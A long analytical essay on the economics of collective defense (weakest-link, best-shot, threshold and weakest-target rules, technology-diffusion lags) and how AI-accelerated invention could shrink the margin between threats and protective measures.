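Defenders stayed closer to the theory, and they sometimes gave up, as it predicts. In the auction version with the larger prize for the attacker, the theory predicts that they defend all four targets 62.5% of the time and none 37.5% of the time. They did so 62% and 30% of the time. But in the lottery version, they varied their spending widely when the theory predicts the same amount on every target. Both sides spent more on average than predicted, as people usually do in experiments of this kind.

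### Making the attacker beat every layer

A defender can reverse the roles on a front by adding redundancy. If two barriers protect it and either is enough to stop an attack, the attacker has to beat both. The attacker then has the weakest-link problem, and the defender has the best-shot problem.

In the opening example, a second independent barrier that also holds 99% of the time would reduce the failure rate at each front to 1 in 10,000. The chance that all 100 fronts hold would rise from 37% to 99%. But the second barrier adds no protection against a flaw that opens both.

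Kovenock and Roberson show that redundancy also helps against an attacker who plans around it. In their auction version, a group of m redundant targets counts as only 1/m of a front. The defender protects at most one target in the group, chosen at random, and the attacker has to strike all of them because it does not know which one is defended.

The defender in the earlier example has four fronts and a prize of 200, and the attacker's prize is 40. The attacker strikes 80% of the time and succeeds 40% of the time. If each front gets a backup, the four pairs count as two fronts. The attacker then strikes 40% of the time and succeeds 20% of the time, and the defender's net gain rises from 40 to 120. If the four extra targets were new fronts instead of backups, the defender would have eight fronts and would gain nothing.

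Many real systems combine weakest-link and best-shot defense. Paarporn and Marden describe a network with several routes between a sender and a receiver. The defender needs one route on which every node is safe, so the attacker has to take at least one node on every route. Adding a node to a route makes that route easier to block, but adding a separate route means the attacker has one more to block.

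### What these models leave out

The budgets in the Blotto formula are fixed, and unspent resources have no other use, so the attacker does not spend its money elsewhere after a successful defense, and the defender does not raise more after a breach. When effort has a cost, as in Kovenock and Roberson's model, a strong defense can discourage attacks, but the attacker still has no reason to fear punishment. Arce and colleagues acknowledge that their model, which covers only defensive measures, cannot show whether killing insurgents in advance prevents attacks or provokes retaliation.

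Both sides also move once, at the same time, so neither can learn from the other. A real attacker can probe a front, find it weak and come back, and a real defender can repair it in the meantime. Arce and colleagues justify simultaneous moves on the grounds that defenders can often hide their resources or move them at random. In the Blotto example with five fronts, if the attacker could see the defender's forces before striking, the defender could do no better than put 2 on every front. The attacker could save up and beat that about half the time, so the defender's chance of success would fall from 75% to about 50%.

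A single breach also costs the defender everything in these models, which exaggerates the danger wherever people can contain the damage.

On the other hand, the models give one defender control of every front, which makes defense look easier than it often is. That defender gains the full value of success and can put equal effort everywhere. If each front has a different owner, as on Anarchia, high costs or mistrust may lead some owners to neglect theirs, and an attacker who can see which fronts are weak will attack those.

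## How to tell which rule a defense follows

Which rule a defense follows affects how much a group should worry about a neglected front, which can endanger everyone under weakest link but may not matter at all under best shot.

### Between the minimum and the maximum

Like Hirshleifer's weighted sums, the generalized mean covers weakest link, best shot and a range of rules between them, but it uses a single exponent r instead of a separate weight for each contribution. For contributions x₁ to xₙ, it is

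M = ((x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r) / n)^(1/r)

M is calculated by raising each contribution to the power r, averaging the results, and taking the r-th root of that average. When r is 1, M is the ordinary average. A higher r gives large contributions more influence, and a lower r gives small ones more.

The table applies the formula to the earlier example, where Ana's effort is 2, Ben's is 5 and Chloe's is 9. The last three columns show how much M rises if Ana, Ben or Chloe alone adds one unit.

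| r | M | Ana adds 1 | Ben adds 1 | Chloe adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward −∞ (weakest link) | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 2.23 | +1.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 3.70 | +0.96 | +0.16 | +0.05 |
| 1 (average) | 5.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 6.06 | +0.14 | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| 10 | 8.07 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.89 |
| Toward +∞ (best shot) | 9 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The exponent also determines how far M falls if Ana stops contributing. At r = 1, M falls from 5.33 to 4.67, and at r = ½ it falls from 4.91 to 3.05. At any r below zero, it falls to zero. A defense with r = −1 therefore improves when Ben or Chloe does more, but only if Ana contributes something.

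Cornes and Hartley use a version that does not divide by n, so r = 1 gives the sum instead of the average. The two extremes are the same in both versions.

### Weaker links and better shots

The economist Richard Cornes analyzed these intermediate cases in 1993. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution has the largest effect, but the others still count. Arce M. and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give the example of pest eradication, where a country benefits from doing more than its neighbors, but gains less and less as it gets further ahead. The largest contribution has the largest effect on a better-shot good, though smaller ones still help. Arce M. and Sandler's examples include polio vaccines, since the second one to arrive was still useful.

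A small departure from strict weakest link can change what people contribute. Suppose three people each have 12 units of income to divide between their own spending and a common defense, and each values the outcome at their own spending multiplied by M. They would all be best off if each contributed 6. Under strict weakest link, any equal contribution from 0 to 6 is an equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley prove that a weaker-link good of this kind has only one equilibrium, and their formula puts it at 3 units each, or 1 unit each if there are eleven people.

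The difference comes from what Ana loses by cutting back a little. If everyone is contributing 6 under strict weakest link, a small cut by Ana lowers M by the same amount. Under a weaker-link rule, it lowers M by only a third as much, so she trims her contribution, and the others have the same reason to trim theirs. The weaker-link rule prevents both the total collapse and the best outcome that are possible under weakest link.

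This result may overstate the problem for defenses that are very close to weakest link. At r = −100, Ana can gain at most about 1% by cutting back alone, and people may not bother to cut back for so little.

Arce M. and Sandler show that the benefits of extra protection also affect how much players contribute. In their games, two players each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. One weaker-link game has seven equilibria, including one in which both players contribute 2. In another, the benefits of extra protection diminish faster, and in every equilibrium one player contributes one unit while the other free rides. Together they net 4, but they would net 8 if both contributed 2.

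In their better-shot game, one player can supply 2 units while the other supplies nothing, as under best shot. In other equilibria, the second player supplies 1 unit, which economists call easy riding. The main supplier then nets 5 instead of 3, and the easy rider nets 7 either way. Easy riding may be fragile, since Cornes and Hartley find that, for one common type of preferences, a high enough r leaves only equilibria with a single contributor, even though a second contribution would still do some good.

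### When enough actors will do

The threshold rule fits vaccination better than the weakest-link rule because an outbreak can die out without everyone being immune. People sometimes describe vaccination as a weakest-link problem because one unvaccinated person can bring a disease into a community.

R₀ is the average number of people an infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix at random, each case infects R₀ × (1 − p) others on average. The outbreak shrinks once this number is below 1, which happens when p is above the herd immunity threshold of 1 − 1/R₀. The threshold is 50% if R₀ is 2, 80% if R₀ is 5, and 95% if R₀ is 20.

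With an R₀ of 5, a fifth of the population can stay unvaccinated if the vaccine works perfectly. If it prevents only 90% of infections, coverage has to reach 89%. With an R₀ of 20, the same vaccine could not produce herd immunity even if everybody took it.

The threshold is less sharp in practice than in the formula. Vaccination below it still protects vaccinated people and slows the spread. If unvaccinated people live near one another, their neighborhood can have an outbreak even when the country is above the threshold.

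Some thresholds apply to the amount contributed instead of the share of actors. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, gives the example of a tsunami early-warning system, which brings no benefit until total contributions are large enough.

If each actor either contributes or does not, best shot is a threshold of one actor and weakest link is a threshold of all actors. Thresholds in between combine the incentives of both. Suppose a defense needs six of ten towns, and each town would rather contribute its share than go without the defense. If exactly six contribute, none of them can stop without ending the protection, as under weakest link, while the other four free ride, as under best shot. If no town has contributed yet, none has a reason to go first.

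### When only the careless actor suffers

*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) describes weakest link as the public goods problem that computer security professionals know best. It contrasts this with weakest target, in which an attacker breaks into the least protected computers and leaves the rest alone. A spammer, for example, needs some computers to send messages from and does not care whose they are.

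Under both the weakest-link and weakest-target rules, the attacker gets in at the weakest point, but the incentives are nearly opposite. Under weakest link, Ben gains by helping Ana improve her security. Under weakest target, Ana's poor security protects Ben, and he only has to stay slightly ahead of her. She then has a reason to overtake him, so no fixed set of efforts is stable, and in equilibrium people choose their efforts at random.

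This race can be very wasteful. Suppose an attacker will certainly strike the least protected of ten firms, the victim will lose 100, and the firms cannot buy insurance. The formulas in *Secure or Insure?* imply that each firm spends 90 on protection on average. The ten firms spend 900 in total, and one still loses 100. If they could agree on a plan, one firm would spend nothing and the others would each spend a little, so the total cost, including the loss, would be just over 100. Grossklags and colleagues suggest using a decoy computer, called a honeypot, as the sacrificial target.

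This result depends on the attacker always succeeding against the weakest firm. In another version of the model, stronger protection can stop the attack, and there is an equilibrium in which every firm protects itself fully if protection costs no more than insurance.

Weakest link and weakest target are hard to tell apart by watching what people do, because people match one another's efforts under both, though for different reasons. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, note that efforts are complements under weakest target, meaning that when one firm does more, its neighbors have a reason to do more too.

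### Four questions to ask

The following questions separate the rules. They are a working test based on where the models differ, not a published method.

1. What happens to the group's protection if one actor does nothing?
2. Can the others make up for it?
3. Does one actor's success protect everybody?
4. Who bears the loss from a failure?

| Rule | One actor does nothing | Others can make up for it | One success protects all | Who bears the loss |
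|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | Protection falls somewhat | Yes | No | Everyone |
| Weakest link | Protection disappears | No | No | Everyone |
| Best shot | No change if another capable actor succeeds | Yes | Yes | Everyone |
| Threshold | No change if enough others contribute | Yes, up to a point | No | Everyone, though not always equally |
| Weakest target | That actor becomes the target | No | No | The careless actor |

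The answer is less clear for weaker-link and better-shot goods. If the others can partly make up for an absent actor, but only by using a lot of resources, the defense is probably a weaker link.

The rule depends on what the defense is meant to prevent. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of a file that many computers share over a network. If an attacker wants to slow down the transfer, the combined effort of all the computers matters, and the rule is summation. If the attacker wants to censor the file, one surviving copy is enough to defeat the attempt, and the rule is best shot.

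Similar activities can also follow opposite rules. Arce M. and Sandler list atmospheric monitoring as a better-shot good, while Sandler lists surveillance for disease outbreaks as a weakest-link good. A likely reason is that gases spread around the world, so one good observatory can measure a global change for everyone. An outbreak starts in one place, and excellent laboratories elsewhere may not detect it until it has spread.

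It can also matter which actor does nothing. Sandler separates ordinary summation from a weighted sum, in which some countries' contributions count for more. In his example of acid rain, a cut in pollution upwind of a forest protects it more than an equal cut downwind, so it helps to ask the first question about several actors.

### One defense, several steps

Many disagreements about which rule applies arise because a defense such as a patch or vaccine goes through several steps, each with its own rule. Invention is usually best shot, provided the inventor shares the result. Production is summation, because a thousand units from one factory are as good as a hundred from each of ten. Adoption can be weakest link or threshold, depending on whether the defense works while some actors still lack it.

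In a hypothetical example, ten towns around a lake need a new filter to keep a poison out of the water. Three laboratories would take 2, 4 and 7 years to design one, so a design is ready after 2 years. Three factories, each making 100 filters a year, then take 3 years to make the 900 that the towns need. The slowest town takes another 6 years to install its share. If one unfiltered sewer is enough to make the lake unsafe, the towns have to wait 11 years in total.

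Doubling the speed of the best laboratory would save 1 year, and adding a fourth factory would save 9 months. Halving the slowest town's installation time would save 3 years. If the lake could tolerate two unfiltered sewers and the eighth-fastest town needed only 2 years for installation, the wait would fall from 11 years to 7 without better technology.

These figures assume that each step starts only when the one before it is finished. If the towns could do all their sewer work without waiting for the filters, the filters would arrive after 5 years and the slowest town would be ready after 6. The lake would then be safe after 6 years. The slowest necessary step would set the date by itself, so faster research would not help.

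### Deflecting an asteroid

*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a policy commentary from Resources, considers a scenario in which a massive asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years. It argues that one country would have enough reason to pay the full cost of deflecting it, and that the only real constraint would be whether the technology worked.

The answers to the four questions confirm that the deflection itself is a best-shot good, because protection is no weaker if a country without rockets does nothing, and everyone bears the loss if all missions fail.

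Finding the asteroid is a separate step. Once it is within view, only one telescope needs to spot it, as long as the astronomers tell everyone. But nobody knows where to look, and each telescope covers only part of the sky, so the search as a whole is closer to summation, and a gap in coverage could delay the discovery.

Sandler notes that several countries may be able to carry out the mission, which creates a coordination problem. Money can help solve it. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two players have incomes of 8 each, and a player's payoff is their remaining income multiplied by the amount of protection. If the first player supplies the protection alone, they contribute 4 and get 16, while the second gets 32. If the first player instead gives 4 units of income to the second, the second contributes 6, and the payoffs are 24 and 36. The transfer leaves both better off and makes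 it clear who should act.

Suppose a spacecraft takes 8 years to build and fly to an asteroid, and has to push it at least 10 years before impact. With 25 years' warning, there are 7 years to spare, so a four-year argument about who should pay would still leave 3. With only 15 years' warning, even a country that started at once would be 3 years too late. More countries building the same kind of spacecraft would not help, because the asteroid was found too late.

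A smaller asteroid that threatened only one region would be a harder case. The countries with rockets might not be the ones in danger, and Sandler points out that poor regions may have no country able to supply a best shot. A failed attempt could also do harm, unlike a missed shot at Hirshleifer's missile. A push too weak to make the asteroid miss the Earth could move the impact from one country to another.

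## Waiting for the first adopter and waiting for the last

In the lake example, everyone knew how many years each town would need. Real groups have to plan without knowing this, but they can estimate how long they will wait under each rule.

Let Tᵢ be the time from the invention of the defense until actor i is ready. As in the example of the three landowners, best-shot protection begins when the first actor is ready, at the smallest Tᵢ, and weakest-link protection begins when the last actor is ready, at the largest Tᵢ. The weakest-link rule therefore takes the minimum of the efforts but the maximum of the times. If k actors are enough, protection begins at the k-th smallest Tᵢ. The group's adoption time is the time at which protection begins.

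### The expected waits

Suppose n actors get ready independently, and each Tᵢ follows an exponential distribution with mean m. Then an actor that is not ready has the same chance of getting ready in the next month no matter how long it has already taken.

With n actors at work, somebody finishes n times as often as a single actor would, so the expected wait for the first is m/n. The remaining n − 1 actors are then no closer to finishing than they were at the start, because the time they have spent does not affect their chances. The next one takes another m/(n − 1) on average, the one after that m/(n − 2), and so on, until the last actor takes m on its own. Adding up these gaps gives the expected waits:

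- First actor: m/n
- k-th actor: m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))
- Last actor: m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

These are standard results in probability, but the following figures are illustrative. Suppose 190 states each take three years on average.

| Protection begins when | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| The first state is ready | 6 days |
| Half are ready (95) | 2.1 years |
| 90% are ready (171) | 6.8 years |
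| All but one are ready (189) | 14.5 years |
| All 190 are ready | 17.5 years |

All the states in this example are equally likely to be slow. The group still waits almost six times as long as the average state takes, because a few of the 190 are bound to be unlucky. Waiting for the last 19 takes more than ten of the 17.5 years.

Adding actors lengthens the wait considerably under weakest link but hardly changes it under a threshold rule. If the defense depended on 1,900 firms instead of 190 states, the expected wait for the last adopter would rise from 17.5 years to 24.4, while the wait for 90% to adopt would rise only from 6.8 years to 6.9. The threshold date is also easier to predict. With 190 states, there is an 80% chance that the 90% mark falls between about 6.0 and 7.7 years, while the 80% range for the last state is 13 to 22 years.

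### Changing the assumptions

Each row of the next table changes one feature of the example. In the second and third rows, the average state still takes three years.

| Assumption | First | 90% | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 days | 6.8 years | 17.5 years |
| All states wait 2 years for the same factory, then take 1 year on average | 2.0 years | 4.3 years | 7.8 years |
| 171 states take 2 years on average and 19 take 12 | 4 days | 6.1 years | 42.6 years |
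| Two states never adopt | 6 days | 7.1 years | Never |

The six-day figure is the least realistic because it assumes that all 190 states could supply the defense and that one of them might finish within a week. If only three states had the necessary scientists and equipment, the expected wait for the first would be a year, and if only one did, it would be three years. Most work also takes some minimum amount of time. If each of the three states needed at least two years for design and testing, and one more year on average after that, the expected wait for the first would be two years and four months, and adding more teams could not bring it below two years.

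Shared causes make states finish closer together. When every state must wait for the same factory, as in the second row, the first adopter finishes later and the last finishes earlier. In the extreme case, a single event such as a treaty makes every state ready on the same day, so best shot and weakest link give the same date.

Even when a defense is equally hard for every state to install, some states can take longer than others. Suppose nobody knows whether installation is easy, taking states one year on average, or hard, taking them five. If both are equally likely, the last state is ready after 5.8 years in the easy case and 29.1 in the hard one. The average is still 17.5 years, but a plan based on it would be off by more than a decade in either case.

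Some states may never adopt. If each has an independent 1% chance of refusing forever, the chance that all 190 eventually adopt is 0.99¹⁹⁰, or 15%. In the other 85% of cases at least one state never adopts, so the expected wait for the last adopter is infinite. A rule that requires only 90% of states can still be met after a few refusals. With two permanent holdouts, the group reaches 90% less than four months later than it would with none. If 20 states refuse, the group can never reach 90%, because only 170 states are left and it needs 171.

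Differences between states lengthen the wait for the last one. A University of Arizona teaching note calculates the expected wait for the later of two actors with different rates by adding the expected time until one finishes to the expected remaining time for the other. If two states each take three years on average, the expected wait for both is 4.5 years. If one takes a year on average and the other five, the expected wait is 5.2 years, because the slower state usually finishes last.

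Engineers meet the same problem in machines that run until their last part fails, where a part that still works is like a state that still lacks the defense. *Equivalence of the Hazard Rate and Usual Stochastic Orders for Parallel Systems* (2019) cites a proof that such a machine tends to last longer if its parts have unequal failure rates than if they all have the average rate. In the third row of the table, making a tenth of the states slow more than doubles the wait for the last state, even though the 90% mark comes slightly sooner.

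### How long technologies have taken to spread

Economists have measured how long countries take to adopt new technologies, from steamships to mobile phones, but their data don't cover defenses specifically. A weakest-link defense could spread more slowly than a phone, because a phone is useful to its buyer straight away and the defense does nothing for its first adopters. It could also spread faster, because a frightened government can order and pay for it. The data are therefore more useful for checking the shape of the model than for predicting when any particular defense will arrive.

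The best-known study, Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimated that countries adopted these technologies an average of 45 years after their invention.

Because records often begin after a technology has arrived, Comin and Hobijn inferred the arrival date from the way its use grew. Growth is usually fast at first and then settles down, so a country whose growth is slowing more sharply than another's probably started more recently. They took the general shape of the growth curve from American data and estimated each country's starting date from its own records. For steam and motor ships, which they date to 1788, they estimate that use began in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

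An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gives a slightly higher average lag of 47 years. About two-thirds of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology produced usable estimates. Most of the rest implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in the usable estimates, and differences between countries accounted for 18%. The method could not assign another 11% to either. The mean m in the model therefore depends more on the technology than on the adopter. Newer technologies also had shorter lags, by about 4.3 years for each decade later that they appeared.

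Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the date when a technology arrives from how much a country then uses it. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, they found an average lag of 42 years before a technology arrived. Lags had fallen faster outside the West than within it, so arrival dates were converging. But the average non-Western country used a technology only 47% as intensively as Western countries did, and this gap was wider for newer inventions.

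In the lag data, a country counts as an adopter once the technology has begun to take hold, even if most people there do not have it. A defense that has to reach every hospital or computer in a country would take longer than the measured lag, and may never reach them all if some places never catch up.

The most recent estimates come from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo. They applied the same method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table compares the exponential model with their figures, using their 99th percentile as the slowest country. The last column is what the formula for the last actor predicts from the average lag and the number of countries.

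| Technology | Countries with usable estimates | Average lag | Slowest country | Slowest country predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones | 49 | 51 years | 111 years | 228 years |
| Electricity | 73 | 49 years | 89 years | 239 years |
| Personal computers | 63 | 14 years | 19 years | 66 years |
| Cellphones | 71 | 14 years | 19 years | 68 years |
| Internet | 43 | 6 years | 10 years | 26 years |

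The model predicts that the slowest country will take four or five times as long as the average, but in these data it took only 1.4 to 2.2 times as long. The model also predicts that the first of the 63 countries would adopt personal computers within three months, but even the fastest took about seven years. A delay shared by all countries, such as the years it takes to turn an invention into something people can buy, would produce both errors. If a defense with an average adoption time of three years spread in the same way, the last state would be ready after roughly four to seven years, not the 17.5 the model predicts.

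That range is probably too optimistic for a weakest-link defense, because the data leave out many of the countries that would matter most. Comin and Hobijn included a country only if it had more than ten years of records for a technology, so a country that never adopted it is missing from the data instead of counted as a very late adopter. Fink and colleagues had usable estimates for only 57% of their combinations. Recent technologies have also had little time to show long lags. The 4G mobile data end in 2023, 14 years after the first commercial network, so they cannot include a country that took 20 years.

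The method is also too imprecise to time very fast adoption. The average lag for 4G is 2 years, but the estimates range from 4 years after its introduction to an impossible 4 years before it.

The assumption that all countries have the same mean does not fit the evidence either. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries rank in much the same order for one technology as for another. Fink and colleagues report that advanced economies typically adopted 20 to 80 years before the world average, while African countries adopted most technologies 10 to 50 years or more after it. The last country to adopt a defense is therefore more likely to belong to a group that is usually late than to have been unlucky.

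Not every new technology spreads quickly, either. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars, against 7 for 3G mobile networks. They suggest that infrastructure, scalability and government support may explain differences among green technologies. The starting date also matters, because they count solar power from the first silicon cell in 1954, decades before it was cheap enough for most uses. A defense that works in a laboratory but costs too much to install could have a similarly long lag.

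### How fast AI is spreading

Generative AI reached many countries almost at once. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70% of global traffic to these tools at launch, but about 25% a month later. By mid-2023, ChatGPT alone had roughly 500 million monthly users.

Widespread use within each country is taking longer. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the previous period. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, the highest of any country, and 31.3% in the United States. For the second half of 2025, Microsoft estimated the share at 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South, and use was growing almost twice as fast in the North.

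Comin and Mestieri drew the same distinction between arrival and use. If a defense needed only a few users in each country, AI's record would suggest a short wait. If it needed 30% of working-age people in every country, the wait would be much longer. Of the 147 economies that Microsoft ranked, only 26 had passed that level by early 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, according to IT-Online, a South African news site.

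The pace is picking up, however. In the previous figures, 18 economies were above 30%, as Hwang reported for DigitalToday. Those 18 had taken about three years to cross the line, and eight more had crossed it by the next set of figures. Under the exponential model, an economy's chance of crossing would stay the same each quarter. A rising chance makes adopters bunch together, as they did with computers and phones, and so brings the last date closer to the average.

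It is harder to tell whether the slowest countries are joining in. Microsoft estimates use from activity on its own platforms, and where it has too little data, it assigns a country its regional average. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), this affects many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa. Our World in Data also notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. An error in these estimates barely changes the world average, but a weakest-link date depends on whichever country is last, and a regional average hides any country that is far behind its neighbors.

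## What changes when dangerous and protective inventions arrive close together

A slow adopter does no harm if the threat takes even longer to appear. For example, a group that needs eight years to put a defense in place will be safe if it gets the defense ten years before the danger arrives. AI could remove most of that head start through compression, in which inventions that would otherwise have taken decades arrive within a few years.

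### A century of invention in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in ten years. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort AI can supply is growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

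Progress would grow more slowly than research effort, since easy discoveries run out and researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another. Taking both into account, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold over that decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, where the computing power used to train AI stops growing, effort rises about 10-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

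Their argument assumes that AI can do nearly all of a researcher's thinking, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which betting markets had expected to take until 2035. But *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research.

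MacAskill and Moorhouse predict that AI will speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and least where slow or expensive experiments are needed, as in drug development. The proof fits this prediction. The rejected papers fit it less well, because AI research is a branch of computer science.

People and institutions would speed up less than research, because people still need time to think, learn and negotiate, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. This difference matters because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, history would take the same course in less time if everything accelerated equally. They illustrate the problem by squeezing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. In that decade, physicists test an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.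 For the people involved, it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced the trial results, possibly because it has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. A month is a short delay now, but if technology advanced ten times as fast, as much would change in that month as now changes in ten months.

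Treaties can take years to negotiate, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that even superintelligent AI would not necessarily speed up negotiations much. But it also suggests that AI could broker agreements that rivals would not reach alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that decision-makers would struggle to keep up with fast progress, not that fast progress would be worse overall.

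### The protection margin

A simple formula shows how uneven acceleration affects a defense. The formula and the figures calculated from it are illustrative and not taken from published work.

Let L be the invention lead at ordinary speed, the number of years by which the defense comes before the threat. Let A be the adoption time at ordinary speed. If the clock starts when someone invents the defense, the threat arrives at L and protection at A, so people have L − A years to spare. If invention speeds up by a factor of s, the threat arrives at L/s. If adoption speeds up by a factor of a, protection arrives at A/a. The difference is the protection margin:

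Protection margin = L/s − A/a

A negative margin means people are exposed for that many years. The table assumes adoption takes eight years under weakest link and six months under best shot.

| Which comes first | Rule | Ordinary speed | Invention 10 times as fast | Invention and adoption 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense, by 10 years | Weakest link | +2 | −7 | +0.2 |
| Defense, by 10 years | Best shot | +9.5 | +0.5 | +0.95 |
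| Threat, by 5 years | Weakest link | −13 | −8.5 | −1.3 |
| Threat, by 5 years | Best shot | −5.5 | −1 | −0.55 |

When the defense comes first, faster invention cuts its lead from ten years to one. That is enough time for a single capable actor that needs six months, but not for a group whose slowest member needs eight years.

For any defense that starts with a lead, the margin turns negative when s/a is greater than L/A. In this example, L/A is 1.25 under weakest link and 20 under best shot. If adoption speed stays the same, the weakest-link margin reaches zero when invention becomes 25% faster, and the best-shot margin reaches zero when invention becomes 20 times as fast. If invention becomes ten times as fast, the weakest-link group stays safe only if it adopts the defense in a year or less, at least eight times as fast as before.

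If invention and adoption speed up equally, a defense that would have been in place before the danger arrived still will be, but with less time to spare. A tenfold speedup cuts a two-year margin to about ten weeks, which leaves little time to recover from a late delivery or a failed installation.

### When the threat comes first

Compression helps when the threat comes first, because people spend less time waiting for someone to invent a defense. In the table, that wait falls from five years to six months, which cuts exposure by four and a half years under both rules. This removes most of the exposure under best shot, where it falls from 5.5 years to 1, but almost two-thirds remains under weakest link, where it falls from 13 years to 8.5.

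Faster invention also makes whether the threat or the defense comes first matter less. At ordinary speed, a weakest-link group that starts ten years ahead of the threat has 15 more years of margin than one that starts five years behind. With invention ten times as fast, the difference is only 1.5 years, and adoption time accounts for nearly all the exposure in both cases.

The formula assumes that the threat and the defense speed up equally, which may not be true if they come from different fields. Suppose that at ordinary speed the defense is 20 years away and the threat is 30. AI speeds up work on the threat tenfold, so the threat arrives in 3 years. The defense needs trials on people, so it speeds up only fourfold and arrives in 5 years, two years after the threat instead of ten years before it. Best-shot protection would then come two and a half years late, and weakest-link protection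 ten years late.

Compression can also bring several threats close together. Suppose five threats would ordinarily arrive 20 years apart, each ten years after the defense against it is invented. The slowest country takes eight years to adopt a defense and can adopt only one at a time, so it finishes each one two years early. If invention becomes ten times as fast, the threats arrive two years apart, each one year after its defense is invented. The country then falls further behind with each threat, from 7 years late for the first to 13 for the second and 31 for the fifth. A best-shot supplier that needs six months for each defense would still finish all five before their threats arrive.

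A strong defense against one threat can even make another worse. An essay in The Course Correct argues that there is no single balance between offense and defense, and gives the hypothetical example of a country that builds impenetrable walls to keep out invaders. A neighbor has contagious biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls make that spread less likely, so an attack becomes more attractive.

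### Slow attackers and growing attacks

Attackers may not be able to use a dangerous invention immediately. If they need D years to deploy it at ordinary speed, and AI speeds this up by a factor of d, the margin becomes

L/s + D/d − A/a

Suppose D is 3 years. The weakest-link defense with a ten-year lead then has a margin of +5 years at ordinary speed. The margin falls to −4 years if only invention becomes ten times as fast, and to −6.7 years if attackers also become ten times as fast.

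The delay between a dangerous invention and the first attack can make a bigger difference to a best-shot defense when the threat is invented five years before the defense. At ordinary speed, people are exposed for 2.5 years. If only invention sped up tenfold, they would be protected two years before the first attack, but if attackers sped up tenfold too, they would be exposed for about eight months.

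Attackers often need less time than defenders. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) notes that exploiting existing weaknesses typically takes less coordination and planning than comprehensive defense. D is also only the wait for the first attacker, while under weakest link A is the wait for the last defender.

In software, D may already be a matter of hours. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe an operator who set a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management servers in August 2026. The agents used two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and made their first break-in less than four hours after starting with an empty workspace. The campaign compromised 395 organizations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. A weapon that somebody has to manufacture would take longer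 to deploy.

The rate of attacks does not affect whether protection arrives in time, but it affects how much harm people suffer if protection is late. Suppose a threat comes five years before its defense, and attacks start at a rate of one a year and double every two years. Under weakest link, 13 years of exposure would bring about 260 attacks. If compression cut the exposure to 8.5 years and attacks grew at the same pace, there would be about 50. But if AI also made attacks double every year, there would be about 520, twice as many as without compression. Under best shot, the number would fall even with this faster growth, from about 17 to one or two.

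When attacks double every year, about half of the attacks during a long exposure come in its last year. Finishing adoption of the defense one year sooner would therefore prevent about half the attacks, even if people had already been exposed for seven years.

Computer worms show how costly an exposed period can be. Lawfare cites an estimate that they caused more than $250 billion in losses, in 2025 dollars, between 1999 and 2004. Whether attacks are now accelerating is less clear. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June 2026, but that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

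### Whether adoption will speed up too

If AI makes invention much faster, the margin of a weakest-link defense depends mostly on how much adoption speeds up (*a*). Experts disagree about how large that speed-up will be, and most of their evidence comes from software and ordinary business.

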